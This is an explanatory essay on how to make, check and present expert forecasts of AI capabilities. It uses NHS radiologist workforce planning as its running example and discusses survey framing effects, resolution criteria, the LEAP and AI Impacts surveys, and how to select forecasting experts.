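# Expert forecasts of AI capabilities: how to make them, check them and make them credible to sponsors and users

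## What technology assessment asks of a forecast, and what credibility means

In an expert forecast of AI capabilities, people with relevant knowledge judge when AI systems will be able to do a stated thing, called a milestone, or how likely they are to be able to do it by a given date. Governments, research funders and companies pay for these forecasts because they have to commit money and people years before anyone can see what AI will do. The sponsor commissions and pays for the forecast, and a user is anyone who acts on it, whether or not they paid.

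England's health ministry faces a decision of this kind. Radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays and scans, train for about twelve years from the start of medical school to a consultant's post, so the training places that ministers fund in 2027 will produce consultants around 2039. The number hospitals will want by then depends partly on when AI can report most scans without a radiologist checking them. If AI can do this by 2031, the country will have trained people for work that has shrunk, but if it takes until 2050 and ministers have cut training places, patients will wait longer. The Royal College of Radiologists, the specialty's professional body, wants to know how many radiologists, oncologists and other consultants the government will train over the next decade.

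The UK government's *Fit for the future* (2025), a ten-year plan for the National Health Service (NHS), describes an NHS with fewer staff in 2035 than planners had projected in 2023, and with AI as "every nurse's and doctor's trusted assistant". When a member of Parliament asked how many fewer, the minister's reply (Smyth, 2025, *Health Services*) left the figure to a separate workforce plan. The King's Fund, a health think tank, called the smaller workforce a valid political choice but wanted ministers to show why they were confident in it.

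The closest thing to an expert forecast on this is in the Health Foundation's *Getting the next workforce plan right* (2026). In 2025 the charity and the Strategy Unit, an NHS analysis team, asked experts from policy, academia and the NHS how fast the service's productivity would grow if current trends continued. Their combined central estimate was 0.7% a year over five years. The government's target is 2% a year over three years, and growth averaged 0.6% a year between 1996/97 and 2018/19. The target and the estimate do not strictly conflict, because ministers intend to change the trend, but anyone who sets training numbers still has to choose one to plan on. The Health Foundation advised ministers to admit the uncertainty about AI and build in regular reviews, which it thought "more credible than a single, fixed projection".

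### Forecasting a technology and assessing it

*Existing Technology Forecasting Methodologies*, a chapter in the US National Research Council's 2010 study of disruptive technologies, defines technology forecasting as predicting the invention, timing, characteristics, performance or spread of a useful machine, material, technique or process. Technology assessment is broader. It studies what a technology may become and how it may affect society, in order to inform a decision. For example, "When will AI report scans unaided?" is a forecasting question. An assessment would also examine the effects on waiting times, missed cancers, legal liability and training posts, and what a health ministry could do about each.

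Technology assessment grew out of forecasting. *Traditional and modern Technology Assessment* (van den Ende, Mulder and colleagues, 1998) describes how think tanks such as RAND forecast technical trends in the 1950s so that large firms and government agencies could adjust their investments. As public worry about side effects grew in the same years, analysts began to study the consequences of technology, especially those that Joseph Coates, an early practitioner, called "unintended, indirect or delayed". A forecaster can predict a device correctly and still be wrong about its consequences. The telephone's promoters introduced it for business, but it turned out to matter at least as much for social life.

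Value judgements enter a technology assessment when someone chooses which problem to study, which effects to count and which methods to use. An assessor who cares about radiologists' workload, for example, will pick different AI milestones from one who cares about missed cancers, before consulting any experts. Critics soon raised this problem with the early view that assessors should forecast the full range of possible consequences, with probabilities, and politicians should then choose. Van Zwanenberg, Ely and Stirling quote a 1976 statement of that view by Harvey Brooks in *Emerging Technologies and Opportunities for International Science and Technology Foresight*. The US Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress from 1972 to 1995, began with much the same idea.

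European institutes later settled on a more modest definition, which the Europäische Akademie (2004) published, in which assessment helps form public and political opinion but leaves the decision to others. The same group noted that clients usually order a study as the basis for a concrete political decision, but don't commit in advance to accepting its findings. The study's authority therefore has to come from results that are hard to ignore, which is why credibility needs separate attention.

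Forecasters use expert opinion where data and theory are insufficient. The National Academies sort forecasting methods into four families: judgement, extrapolation of trends, models, and scenarios or simulations. Extrapolation works as long as the forces behind a trend hold steady. Models need a theory of how the parts of a system interact, and nobody has one for social and economic change. For example, the test scores of AI that reads scans unaided may well show a trend, but there is no agreed rule for working out from a score how ready a hospital is to do without the radiologist, so somebody has to judge that.

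In *Better Forecasts, Better Plans, Better Results* (2003), Vanston recommended expert judgement for poorly defined situations but warned that it has limited value where users need quantitative rigour. Sponsors of AI forecasts tend to face poorly defined situations but still want a number.

Elicitation means getting people to state a judgement as a date or a probability, and it takes several forms. A survey asks many people the same questions once, and they answer separately. In a Delphi study, a method developed at RAND, experts answer anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and answer again. A standing panel asks the same people new or repeated questions over months or years. A forecasting tournament sets many questions with fixed deadlines, scores every participant's forecasts against what happened, and ranks the participants.

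### Medians, quartiles and distributions

Suppose eleven experts each name the year in which they expect AI to report most scans unaided, and they answer 2027, 2028, 2028, 2029, 2030, 2032, 2035, 2038, 2045, 2060 and 2100. The median is the middle answer, 2032. The lower quartile, 2028, and the upper quartile, 2045, mark off the lowest and highest quarters of the list, so about half the answers lie between them. The mean, or average, is 2041, which is later than eight of the eleven answers. The answer of 2100 accounts for much of the gap between the mean and the median. If it were 2300 instead, the mean would rise to 2059 but the median would not change. The median can also be calculated when a few people answer "never", which is impossible for the mean.

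A single year doesn't show how sure an expert is, so many studies ask for a probability distribution, which assigns probabilities to all the possible years. One expert might give a 10% chance by 2028, 50% by 2034 and 90% by 2070, and leave the last 10% for later or never. This expert's median is 2034, which means they think the event is as likely to happen by then as to happen later or never, so the median is not quite a prediction that it will happen in 2034.

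Users can easily confuse disagreement among experts with each expert's own uncertainty. Eleven experts could all give 2034 as their median while each remained deeply unsure. The quartiles of their medians would then coincide, and a hasty user would mistake their agreement for near-certainty.

### Accuracy, calibration, credibility and usefulness

Accuracy is how close a forecast came to what happened. Calibration is how well stated probabilities match how often the events happen, and it takes many forecasts to measure. If a calibrated forecaster gives each of many events a 70% chance, about seven in ten will occur. Calibration alone is not very useful. If a fifth of the milestones on a list arrive on time, a person who answers "20%" for every one is perfectly calibrated but gives the sponsor no help in deciding which to prepare for.

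Credibility is how ready sponsors and users are to believe a forecast, and usefulness is how much the forecast improves a decision. Of the four qualities, only credibility can be seen on the day of publication, because the others take years to show.

Suppose that in 2027 a ministry receives two forecasts of when AI will read chest X-rays without a doctor's check. One is a two-page note from six people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. It gives a median of 2030 but no names or reasons. The other is a ninety-page report from forty professors, with a full account of their method and a foreword by a royal college. It gives a median of 2042. The ministry sets the note aside and plans for 2042, but the capability arrives in 2030.

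The officials acted reasonably. In 2027 nobody could check either date, so they had to judge the forecasts by the forecasters' names, reasons, method and past record, and the note contained almost none of these. One accurate forecast doesn't prove that the six knew better, because a single outcome is weak evidence of anyone's skill. Their median of 2030 also meant that they thought a later date as likely as an earlier one.

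Vanston, who founded a forecasting consultancy, said a forecast must be valid, meaning based on solid facts and proven techniques, and credible to the people who decide, whatever the forecaster thinks of it. He deliberately avoided the word "accurate". He argued that a forecast is valuable to the extent that it improves decisions, and that some of the best forecasts never come true because somebody acted to prevent what they described.

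Vanston's longest example concerns a chemical company whose larger rival had a catalyst for making a better and cheaper plastic. There were no sales data on the new plastic to extrapolate, so the consultants used the curve of an earlier switch from one plastic to another, and a Delphi survey to judge how vulnerable each market was. They then had people inside and outside the company list events that might upset the forecast. Fourteen of the seventeen important events pointed to faster adoption, so the consultants moved their forecast dates earlier. The company concluded that it could hold its existing sales but that all the growth would go to the new plastic. It looked for a research partner and found one in Europe. Vanston does not report whether the sales curves proved right, and his standard for a forecast hardly requires it.

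The National Academies adopt this standard, under which a forecast succeeds if it leads to better decisions than would have been made without it. The aim is sensible but hard to test, because nobody can observe what the same company would have done without the forecast. That also makes the standard convenient for people who sell forecasts, since failure is hard to show. Usefulness still depends largely on accuracy. The ministry acted on the professors' credible forecast of 2042 and might have done better with no forecast. A forecast with a wrong date may still help people think through possibilities, but a ministry that uses the date to set training places needs it to be roughly right.

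### What to check before trusting the inputs

Since users cannot check accuracy in advance, the National Academies advise them to examine what went into the forecast. Their checks come from an article by John Vanston and Lawrence Vanston. For statistical data there are five:

- currency: whether the data are recent enough for the field
- completeness: whether forecasters can consider all the relevant information
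- potential bias: how the data came about, and whether the source has an interest in how others read them
- gathering technique, since small changes of wording can shift the results of an opinion poll
- relevancy: whether the item affects the outcome at all

When a forecast relies on expert opinion, the experts should have demonstrated knowledge of a relevant area. The National Academies add that some of the best experts are not the best publicized. Users should allow for bias, and the group should be balanced, with a range of disciplines and, where appropriate, cultures.

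The list for experts looks too short. Currency and gathering technique appear only under statistics, but question wording can affect experts' answers as well as voters', and an opinion about AI can become outdated as fast as a dataset. More seriously, neither list includes a check on whether the expert has forecast well before. "Demonstrated knowledge" means knowledge of the subject, and it is an open question how much that helps a person predict when future developments will happen.

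Vanston also advised combining several methods, partly because every decision-maker would then find at least one to relate to and so accept the result. He may be right that this persuades people, but agreement between methods is evidence for a forecast only if the methods could have disagreed. Three methods that all rely on the same dozen experts could not have disagreed by much.

### Why AI is a hard case

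People do not agree on what the milestones are. The US Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), part of the annual defence law, requires a committee of senior defence officials to analyse the forecast path of technologies that could lead to artificial general intelligence, loosely a machine with human-level ability across most mental work. The committee must report by 31 January 2027. The section defines "artificial intelligence" and "innovation ecosystem" but not artificial general intelligence, so two members could agree on every fact about the AI of 2030 and still dispute whether a forecast had come true.

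Even when the subject of a forecast is clear, the forecaster has to choose how to measure it. Vanston describes two studies of American road deaths over the same eight decades or so. Deaths per mile driven fell dramatically, while deaths per registered driver hardly changed, because people drove more. Both analysts were right, but a user who saw only one graph would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other measure.

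Feedback is also slow. The National Academies classify forecasts of up to five years as short-term, those of five to ten years as medium-term, and anything longer as highly uncertain. A forecast made today for 2040 will be scored in 2040, long after the ministry has trained its radiologists. Checking calibration requires many resolved forecasts, and distant AI milestones provide hardly any, so a sponsor has to infer skill from shorter-term questions or from a record of past AI forecasts that includes misses in both directions.

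Experts can have a stake in what they forecast. Many of the people who know the newest AI systems best work for the companies that build them, and often own shares in those companies, which can raise money more easily when forecasts give early dates. Radiologists can have the opposite interest. They know better than anyone what reading a scan involves, but their Royal College also wants the government to give radiology priority for growth. An expert's stake doesn't show that a particular forecast is wrong, and a sponsor who excluded everyone with a stake would lose much of the knowledge along with the bias.

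AI can also advance before a study is published, as the delays to the English NHS workforce plan show. The health secretary, Wes Streeting, first promised the plan for autumn 2025, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Streeting pledges autumn workforce plan as MPs discuss ten-year health plan*. EMJ's *2026*, a medical journal's look at the year ahead, gave the date as spring 2026. In May 2026, *NHS to recruit fewer staff but more GPs, leaked plan suggests* (Dean, 2026) described a draft in which the service would recruit fewer people and rely more on AI. In October the chancellor announced a review of NHS productivity and AI, according to *Budget 2026* (Pye, 2026). By 3 December the plan had been delayed to the new year, according to PoliticsHome's *The NHS workforce debate is focused on the wrong questions* (2026). If an expert had forecast a date for the planners in July 2025, some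 eighteen months of new AI models would have come out before the public could read the plan.

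## Writing a question that experts can answer and events can settle

A forecasting question needs resolution criteria, a written rule for deciding whether the event has happened, before anyone answers it. Suppose a health ministry asks "When will AI report scans without a radiologist?" without setting any. Experts will give dates, but each will apply a private rule, so the dates will refer to different events. In 2035, officials might also disagree about whether it had happened, with one pointing to software that reads chest X-rays alone at night and another to the radiologist who still signs off every cancer scan.

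### Six choices in drafting

The drafter first chooses the capability to ask about. It can be a single task, such as reading a chest X-ray, or a whole occupation, such as radiology, which includes many other tasks, such as talking with surgeons. The broadest target in common use covers all work. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), which surveyed AI researchers, defines high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as existing when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents were to ignore any advantage that comes simply from being human, such as being acceptable as a juror.

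The next part of the question is the test, the observation that would show the capability. For X-rays, this could be a trial in which software and radiologists read the same ten thousand films, and doctors who know how each patient fared count the misses. A score on a fixed set of old images is easier to collect, but a system can do well on that set and still do badly on images from another hospital's scanner.

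Cost and reliability conditions exclude stunts, such as one correct reading that took £5,000 of computing. These limits vary between questions in the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey by the Forecasting Research Institute. In one question, computing may cost no more than a 2025 professional's pay for the same working time, and the system must typically be as reliable as the professionals. This wording appears in Bouchard's critique of the panel, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025). Another question, described in the Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), allows up to five times the cost of equivalent human labour. A system three times as expensive as a person would meet the second limit but not the first.

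The drafter also has to choose whether to ask about feasibility or adoption. AI Impacts told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption". Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues describe the test for single tasks in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the journal article on the same survey. A task counted as feasible once one of the best-resourced labs could manage it within a year if it chose to, even if no lab ever did. A ministry funding training posts cares more about adoption, which also depends on regulators, insurers and hospital budgets.

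Adoption questions usually include a figure for current use, which can influence the answers. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert expected generative AI to assist 18% of US work hours by 2030. The organisers had shown panellists a starting level of 2%, taken from an early version of a paper. A later version implied about 4.1%. An expert who expected use to grow ninefold would have answered 18% with the first figure and about 37% with the second.

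A question needs an exact deadline, because "by 2030" can mean the first day of that year or the last. It also needs a date for the human performance used as the comparison, because radiologists who work with AI may get better at their jobs, which would raise the standard a machine has to beat. LEAP's organisers fixed human performance at its 2025 level, while the HLMI definition gives no year.

Finally, somebody has to decide whether the event has happened, and the drafter should plan for the possibility that the chosen source is no longer available. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) also asked about AI-assisted work hours, a question that a future edition of an existing study is meant to settle. If nobody repeats the study, the Forecasting Research Institute will appoint experts to pick a substitute.

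### Three targets in use

Sponsors will find three kinds of target in current forecasts: HLMI, the definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) in LEAP's eighth survey (Wave 8, April and May 2026), and a threshold on a benchmark, which is a standard test for AI models. LEAP's benchmark question uses a measure from the evaluation group METR called the time horizon, which is how long a human would need for the software tasks that a model completes at a set success rate. An eight-hour horizon at 80% success means that the model succeeds four times in five on tasks that would take a human expert eight hours, though the model itself may need only minutes.

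| | HLMI | AGI in LEAP Wave 8 | Eight-hour time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Every task | At least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | Software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more |
| Standard | Better than human workers | Better than the 90th-percentile professional of 2025 | 80% success |
| Cost | Below that of human workers | At most five times that of equivalent human labour | No limit in the score itself |
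| Feasible or available | Feasible | Commercially available | Shown by a model on the test |
| Who decides | Nobody named | More than half of LEAP panellists | METR's measurements |

High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is the closest to what people worry about, but the hardest to settle. A single task that is hard to automate is enough to delay it, and the definition doesn't specify who would check whether machines can do all the others.

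The AGI definition excludes physical work and allows some failure. A system could fail at a tenth of the tasks in every office job and still qualify. If only radiologists can do that tenth of their work, hospitals will still need radiologists. The Forecasting Research Institute also describes the milestone in two ways in the same article. The main text sets the bar at the 90th-percentile professional, but a footnote describes a system that beats "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical tasks. A journalist who copied the footnote would attach the experts' dates to a harder milestone.

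The time horizon is much easier to check, since anyone can compare METR's figure with the threshold. But it covers only software tasks, so it is a poor guide to when a hospital could manage without radiologists. A sponsor can reasonably ask about both kinds of target, using the benchmark to find out within a few years who forecasts well and the broader milestone to inform the decision.

### HLMI and full automation of labor

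AI Impacts also asked about full automation of labor (FAOL), the point when machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task can presumably do every occupation, and FAOL should arrive with HLMI or soon after. The 1,714 answers on HLMI combined to give a 50% chance by 2047, while the 774 answers on FAOL, from other participants in the same survey, combined to give a 50% chance by 2116.

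Grace and colleagues found a gap of more than sixty years in 2016, 2022 and 2023, so the 69-year gap was not peculiar to one survey. The gap was widest in 2022, at 104 years, when the dates were 2060 for HLMI and 2164 for FAOL. The dates are closer together at lower probabilities, where respondents gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and of FAOL by 2037. Grace and colleagues say they do not know what causes the gap, but they suggest several possibilities, each with different consequences for anyone using the dates.

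The gap may be a framing effect, meaning that the wording alone changed the answers. In that case, respondents had the same event in mind both times, and swapping "tasks" for "occupations" moved their forecast by two generations, so neither date deserves much trust. Averaging the two would not help, because nobody knows which wording moved people further from the date they would give on reflection.

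Respondents may instead have had different events in mind. A surgeon is accountable for deaths during surgery and trains junior surgeons, and people may not think of these as tasks. One of the LEAP report's authors, replying to Bouchard, said that people could reasonably dispute whether tasks and occupations are equivalent. Both dates could then reflect what respondents believed, and a ministry planning whole posts would want the later one. But respondents would have to believe that, once machines can do every task in a job, they will need roughly another seventy years to do the rest of it, and the survey provides no evidence that respondents believe this.

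Another difference is that only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption". If that explains the gap, the 2047 date applies only if there is no such disruption, and a planner should expect HLMI somewhat later. The instruction probably can't explain the whole 69-year gap, though, unless respondents thought war or collapse very likely.

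Question order may matter more. Before the FAOL question, respondents gave automation dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then thought of an occupation that would be among the last to become automatable, and dated that too. This may have been good preparation, because FAOL depends on the last occupation. If so, 2116 is the more considered answer and the HLMI group overlooked the hard cases. Alternatively, thinking about such a hard job may have led respondents to give too late a date.

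Another result from the survey modestly supports the earlier date. The organisers asked researchers how far their own area had come towards human level since they entered it, then projected how long the rest would take at the same pace. The median projection was 19 years, much closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 for FAOL. The support is only modest because each projection covers a single area and depends on the same researchers' impressions.

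Researchers cannot separate the explanations with the existing data because the wording, the assumption and the order all changed together. An experiment could vary them one at a time, for example by giving some respondents the FAOL question without the list of jobs. Until someone runs that experiment, anyone who quotes 2047 should also quote 2116.

### Fixing the probability or fixing the year

The same survey contained a second framing effect, and here the organisers had set up the comparison deliberately. They gave half the respondents fixed probabilities, asking in how many years HLMI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing. They gave the other half fixed years, asking for the chance of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years. (For most other milestones the last interval was 50 years. The 40 was a slip in an earlier survey, which the organisers kept so that results stayed comparable.)

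A person who names 2040 as the year with a 50% chance should also answer "50%" when asked for the chance by 2040. But Grace and colleagues found that the 50% point was 17 years away (about 2040) for people given fixed probabilities and 34 years away (about 2057) for people given fixed years. Fixed years also produced later dates in the 2016 and 2022 surveys. The published date of 2047 combines both groups, so it depends partly on the decision to split the sample in half.

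Here the event, the assumption and the order of questions were the same for everyone, so the other explanations of the gap between HLMI and FAOL cannot apply. The cause may be that people take a list of 10, 20 and 40 years as the range in which the answer should fall, and spread their probabilities across it.

A sponsor who repeats a question in the same words can learn something from the change in the answers, even if the wording makes their level unreliable. Even the longer of the two 2023 figures, 34 years, was shorter than the 37 years that the combined answers gave in 2022, so the expected date had moved closer with either form of the question.

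With very small probabilities, the form of the question can matter far more. In a 2023 study of existential risk, college graduates' median estimate of the chance of human extinction was 5% when they answered as a percentage. When they answered as "1 in X", with examples such as the odds of a lightning strike, it was 1 in 15 million, according to Bouchard. AI researchers are more used to numbers and may be less easily swayed, but their own 17-year gap suggests that the form of the question affects them too.

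### How a share of votes became a probability

In the summer of 2025, LEAP's organisers gave panellists three descriptions of AI at the end of 2030, labelled slow, moderate and rapid progress. They asked what percentage of panellists would choose each one, when that date came, as the best match for the general level of AI progress. The average expert answered 23% for rapid and 28% for slow.

In the first version of the report, released on 10 November 2025, Murphy and colleagues restated this as a "23% chance" that the world would most closely mirror the rapid scenario. The institute's announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, went further by dropping the words "most closely" and giving a 23% chance of a rapid scenario.

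But an expected share of votes is not a probability, as Bouchard showed with an example. Suppose someone asks what percentage of volcanologists in 2050 will say that a certain Icelandic volcano has erupted since the question was asked. Nearly all of them will agree on whether it erupted, so the percentage will be close to 0 or 100. A person who thinks an eruption 51% likely would therefore answer "100%", and one who thinks it 49% likely would answer "0%", though they assign almost the same probability to an eruption.

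Forecasters who try to give the average share over all possible futures run into a different problem. Let *p* be the chance of rapid progress, *a* the share of the panel that will say "rapid" if progress is rapid, and *b* the share that will say it anyway if progress is not. The expected share is

*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b*

If the panel is always unanimous and right, *a* is 100%, *b* is 0 and the result is *p*, but real panels disagree. One expert might give rapid progress a 10% chance (*p*), and expect 80% of the panel to vote "rapid" if it happens (*a*) and 17% to do so if it doesn't (*b*). That expert should answer 0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.17, or about 23%. An expert who is certain that the evidence will be mixed and that 23% of the panel will vote "rapid" would give the same answer, and so would one who sees a 23% chance of progress so fast that nobody could deny it.

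The best answer also depends on the scoring rule. An expert might see a 23% chance of a unanimous "rapid" and a 77% chance of no "rapid" answers at all. If the organisers will score the squared error, the expert's best answer is 23%. If they will score the absolute error, the best answer is 0%, because it has a 77% chance of being exactly right.

Bouchard first complained, in mid-November, that the slow scenario assumed too much progress. It included AI that could handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours, and home robots that could load a dishwasher. Panellists who expected less than that had no lower option, and Bouchard worried that this would pull their answers up. One of the report's authors replied that "best matching" covered anything slower, but agreed that the report should include those words. On 20 November Bouchard added the point about shares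 and probabilities. The author defended the use of probabilities, but another forum writer, who posts as titotal, raised the issue with the institute. By 2 December the report said that the average expert expected 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario.

The new sentence matches the question the organisers asked, but we still can't tell which question the panellists answered. If the report's writers could mistake a share for a probability, some panellists probably did too. The 23% is best treated as a rough sign that experts considered rapid progress a minority possibility.

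### Letting a panel's later opinion settle a question

LEAP's organisers chose the awkward wording so that the answers could be scored. No instrument can measure whether the world of 2030 matches a page of description, so if they had asked for the chance of rapid progress, nobody could have scored the answers. A vote by the panel gives them an outcome to score. The report's author told Bouchard that this made it possible to reward accurate answers, and that it relied on the wisdom of crowds, the tendency of a group's combined judgement to be more accurate than that of most of its members. A panel can also use common sense to judge an AI system that meets the literal terms of a test but is useless in practice.

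The obvious weakness is that panellists disagree about how to interpret what they see. According to the same author, some people thought the slow scenario had already happened in 2025, while Bouchard considered that scenario close to AGI. The panel will also have changed by 2030, and some voters will have an interest in vindicating their own earlier forecasts.

The confusion between shares and probabilities, at least, is easy to avoid. In Wave 8 the organisers asked for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP panellists would agree that AGI exists. This will either happen or not, so a percentage answer is clearly a probability. Karger and colleagues asked how likely it was that the median member of an expert panel would agree, at the end of 2030, that a certain kind of household robot was on sale. They set specific conditions, which leave the panel much less to argue about.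 The robot had to do at least four of five listed chores as well as the median human, and succeed in more than 99% of attempts. They added in a note that one robot had to do all four, so a robot vacuum cleaner and a separate laundry machine could not be counted together.

Even in this form, the experts are estimating the chance that a panel will say a claim is true, which may differ from the chance that it is true. A sponsor who wants the experts' own view of the claim should ask for it in a separate question, accept that nobody can score the answer, and publish both answers.

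### Rewriting "AI can do a scientist's job by 2030"

As it stands, the sentence leaves open which scientist, which parts of the job, how well, at what price and who says so. A version that events could settle might read:

> Will an AI system on public sale by 31 December 2030 match postdoctoral researchers in computational biology in a blind trial? The trial uses 40 projects that postdocs completed in 2027, each in about three months. A national academy has kept the projects sealed. The system gets the same brief and data as the postdocs and no human help. Its computing for each project may cost no more than three months of a postdoc's pay. Referees compare the system's report on each project with the postdoc's, without knowing which is which. The system passes if they rate its report equal or better on at least 20 of the 40 projects and find fatal errors in no more of its reports than in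 the postdocs'. The academy announces the result by 30 June 2031. If it has not held the trial by then, fifteen computational biologists, whom it names in 2027, decide by majority vote whether any system on sale by 31 December 2030 would have passed.

Each clause closes off an argument that somebody would otherwise have in 2031:

- **Computational biology** rules out the objection that the system cannot hold a pipette.
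- **On public sale by 31 December 2030** excludes a prototype that only its makers have seen, and a dispute over whether "by 2030" ended on New Year's Day.
- **Forty sealed projects from 2027** prevent a company from choosing its best results, and stop the system from finding the postdocs' reports online. They also keep out the postdocs of 2030, who may lean on AI so heavily that the trial would compare one machine with another.
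- **No human help** excludes the scientist who quietly steers the system past every dead end.
- **The cost limit** rules out a success that no university could afford.
- **Blind referees** keep admiration or dislike of AI out of the marks.
- **The limit on fatal errors** excludes a system that is often brilliant and sometimes invents its data.
- **The fifteen biologists** prevent the question from lapsing if the academy loses interest.

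The question is about feasibility, so a pass would not show that any university had stopped hiring postdocs. It is also expensive to settle, since forty three-month projects come to ten years of postdoc salary. Chance would affect the result too. If the system and the postdocs were equally good and the referees never declared a tie, the system would reach the pass mark of 20 out of 40 only about 56% of the time. More projects would reduce this noise but cost more. A sponsor with less money could go straight to the vote and keep the other clauses as instructions to the fifteen biologists.

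The trial also leaves out parts of a postdoc's job, such as choosing what to study and training students. Most of the question's clauses make a "yes" less likely, though choosing a field that people can practise at a desk makes it more likely. An expert could, without contradiction, give the original sentence a 60% chance and this question 35%, so the sponsor should publish the 35% with the question's wording, not the original sentence.

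## Deciding who counts as an expert on future AI

An engineer who trains AI models can explain why one design learns faster than another. Predicting when hospitals could stop checking an AI's scan reports takes other knowledge too, such as how much companies will spend on computing and which research problems will prove hard. No profession trains people to combine all this knowledge into a predicted date. As the careers charity 80,000 Hours points out in *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a researcher can publish AI papers by specialising in one type of algorithm and still be a poor judge of trends across the field. A sponsor therefore has to choose among people who each know part of the problem, and the choice can change the forecast.

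### When expert judgement deserves trust

How well a profession's members judge depends largely on their tasks. In *Competence in experts*, the psychologist Shanteau (1992) argued that researchers had paid too little attention to those tasks. He found good performance in chess masters, livestock judges, test pilots and insurance analysts, and poor performance in stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, court judges and intelligence analysts. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists because they did some tasks well and others badly.

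*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) gives two main conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must be regular enough to offer reliable clues about what will happen, and the expert must have been able to learn those clues through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Nurses in intensive care units for newborns meet both conditions, and some could detect a dangerous infection before the blood test came back positive. Stock pickers don't meet the first, because share prices already reflect public information.

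The psychologists Kahneman and Klein had expected to disagree, since Kahneman had spent his career studying the errors of intuition and Klein had studied fire commanders whose intuitions were excellent. But they agreed that confidence is a poor guide to accuracy, and that most professionals are skilled at only some of the tasks people ask of them and often can't tell which ones. An AI researcher may be very good at judging whether a training run will work but have no skill in predicting when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will arrive.

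The best-known evidence on forecasting comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who collected about 28,000 predictions from some 280 political and economic experts. Gardner and Tetlock summarised the results in Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* (2011). The average expert did slightly better than random guessing and slightly worse than always predicting more of the same. The better forecasters were no more qualified than the worse ones and had no more access to secret information. They drew on many sources, doubted themselves and often said "however".

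Tetlock's study can't support Kahneman and Klein's conclusion that long-term political forecasting is impossible, because its main forecasts ran for no more than five years. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scored some forecasts that people had made in 1988 and 1997 for up to 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting border changes.

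The specialists' advantage on nuclear weapons even grew as forecasts looked further ahead. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* reports that specialists scored 0.97 on 25-year forecasts, compared with 0.89 for generalists. The score is the chance that a forecaster gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen case that happened than to one that didn't, so guessing earns 0.5.

These results are a reason not to dismiss long-range expertise, though Tetlock and colleagues warn that their samples were small and their measure of expertise was crude. They also picked subjects that change slowly and have known causes. Forecasters score better by putting cases in the right order, which is easier than predicting when they will happen. AI experts might be able to say which jobs machines will learn first and still be wrong by decades about when.

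### Months ahead and decades ahead

In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) applied these conditions to predicting when human-level AI will arrive. They found that only one clearly favoured the forecasters, namely that everyone expects some errors. Forecasts about the next few months meet more of the conditions.

| Condition | AI forecasts for months ahead | AI forecasts for decades ahead |
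|---|---|---|
| Regular environment | Partly, since test scores often follow a trend for a while | Doubtful, since discoveries, investment and politics all matter |
| Quick, clear feedback | Yes, with good resolution criteria | No, the answer may come after the expert retires |
| Practice on similar cases | Dozens of questions a year | None, since HLMI can arrive only once |
| Stable subject | No, new models and tests keep replacing old ones | No |
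| Problem that divides into parts | Often | Yes, but somebody has to guess most of the parts |

A person could become skilled at short-term forecasts, and a sponsor could check whether they had. Nobody has had the practice or feedback normally needed to become skilled at long-term ones, so a sponsor who wants a forecast for 2040 or beyond is buying informed opinion of unproven quality.

Skill at forecasting three months ahead may not carry over to forecasting twenty years ahead. Weather forecasters are among the best-calibrated professionals because they make explicit predictions and soon learn the result, but Gardner and Tetlock note that weather forecasts more than a week ahead are little better than a coin toss. According to Kahneman and Klein, short-term success can also give experts false confidence, because they get late, sparse and ambiguous feedback on their long-term failures.

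However, the two conditions apply to intuition, which forecasters don't have to rely on. Armstrong and Sotala recommended dividing the problem into parts and practising on related questions where feedback is available. This gives sponsors a reason to prefer candidates who can explain their reasoning.

### Five ways to choose

A publication record is the easiest qualification to check, and AI Impacts used it to find its respondents. This criterion selects people who have advanced some part of the field, but misses engineers who build commercial systems without publishing and economists who study how technologies spread. Lifetime citation counts also favour older researchers. Müller and Bostrom (2016) selected the hundred most cited AI authors for a survey in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, and had to replace those who had died. A sponsor can check a list of experts by counting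 how many have published on the kind of model now in use.

Choosing experts by job or rank brings in people who have access to information and whose names a minister will recognise. But *Foxes vs Hedgehogs*, a blog summary of Tetlock's results, reports that the better-known experts were slightly less accurate. Choosing famous experts may therefore make a panel more credible but slightly less accurate. Choosing by rank also excludes the junior staff who use the newest systems every day. The sponsor should ask candidates when they last built or tested a current model, and be suspicious if their answers repeat their employers' press releases.

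Peer nomination works for fire commanders because their colleagues have watched them put out fires. Nobody has watched an AI researcher predict HLMI correctly, so colleagues can only judge by reputation or by whether they agree with the person. Larrick and Feiler's *Expertise in Decision Making* similarly distinguishes expertise based on peers' opinion from expertise shown by superior, repeatable performance. Nomination also leaves out people who have few connections or whom their colleagues find irritating. To detect a clique, the sponsor can start with several nominators who don't know each other and record who named whom. If most of the names lead back to one institute, the panel mainly represents that institute's opinion.

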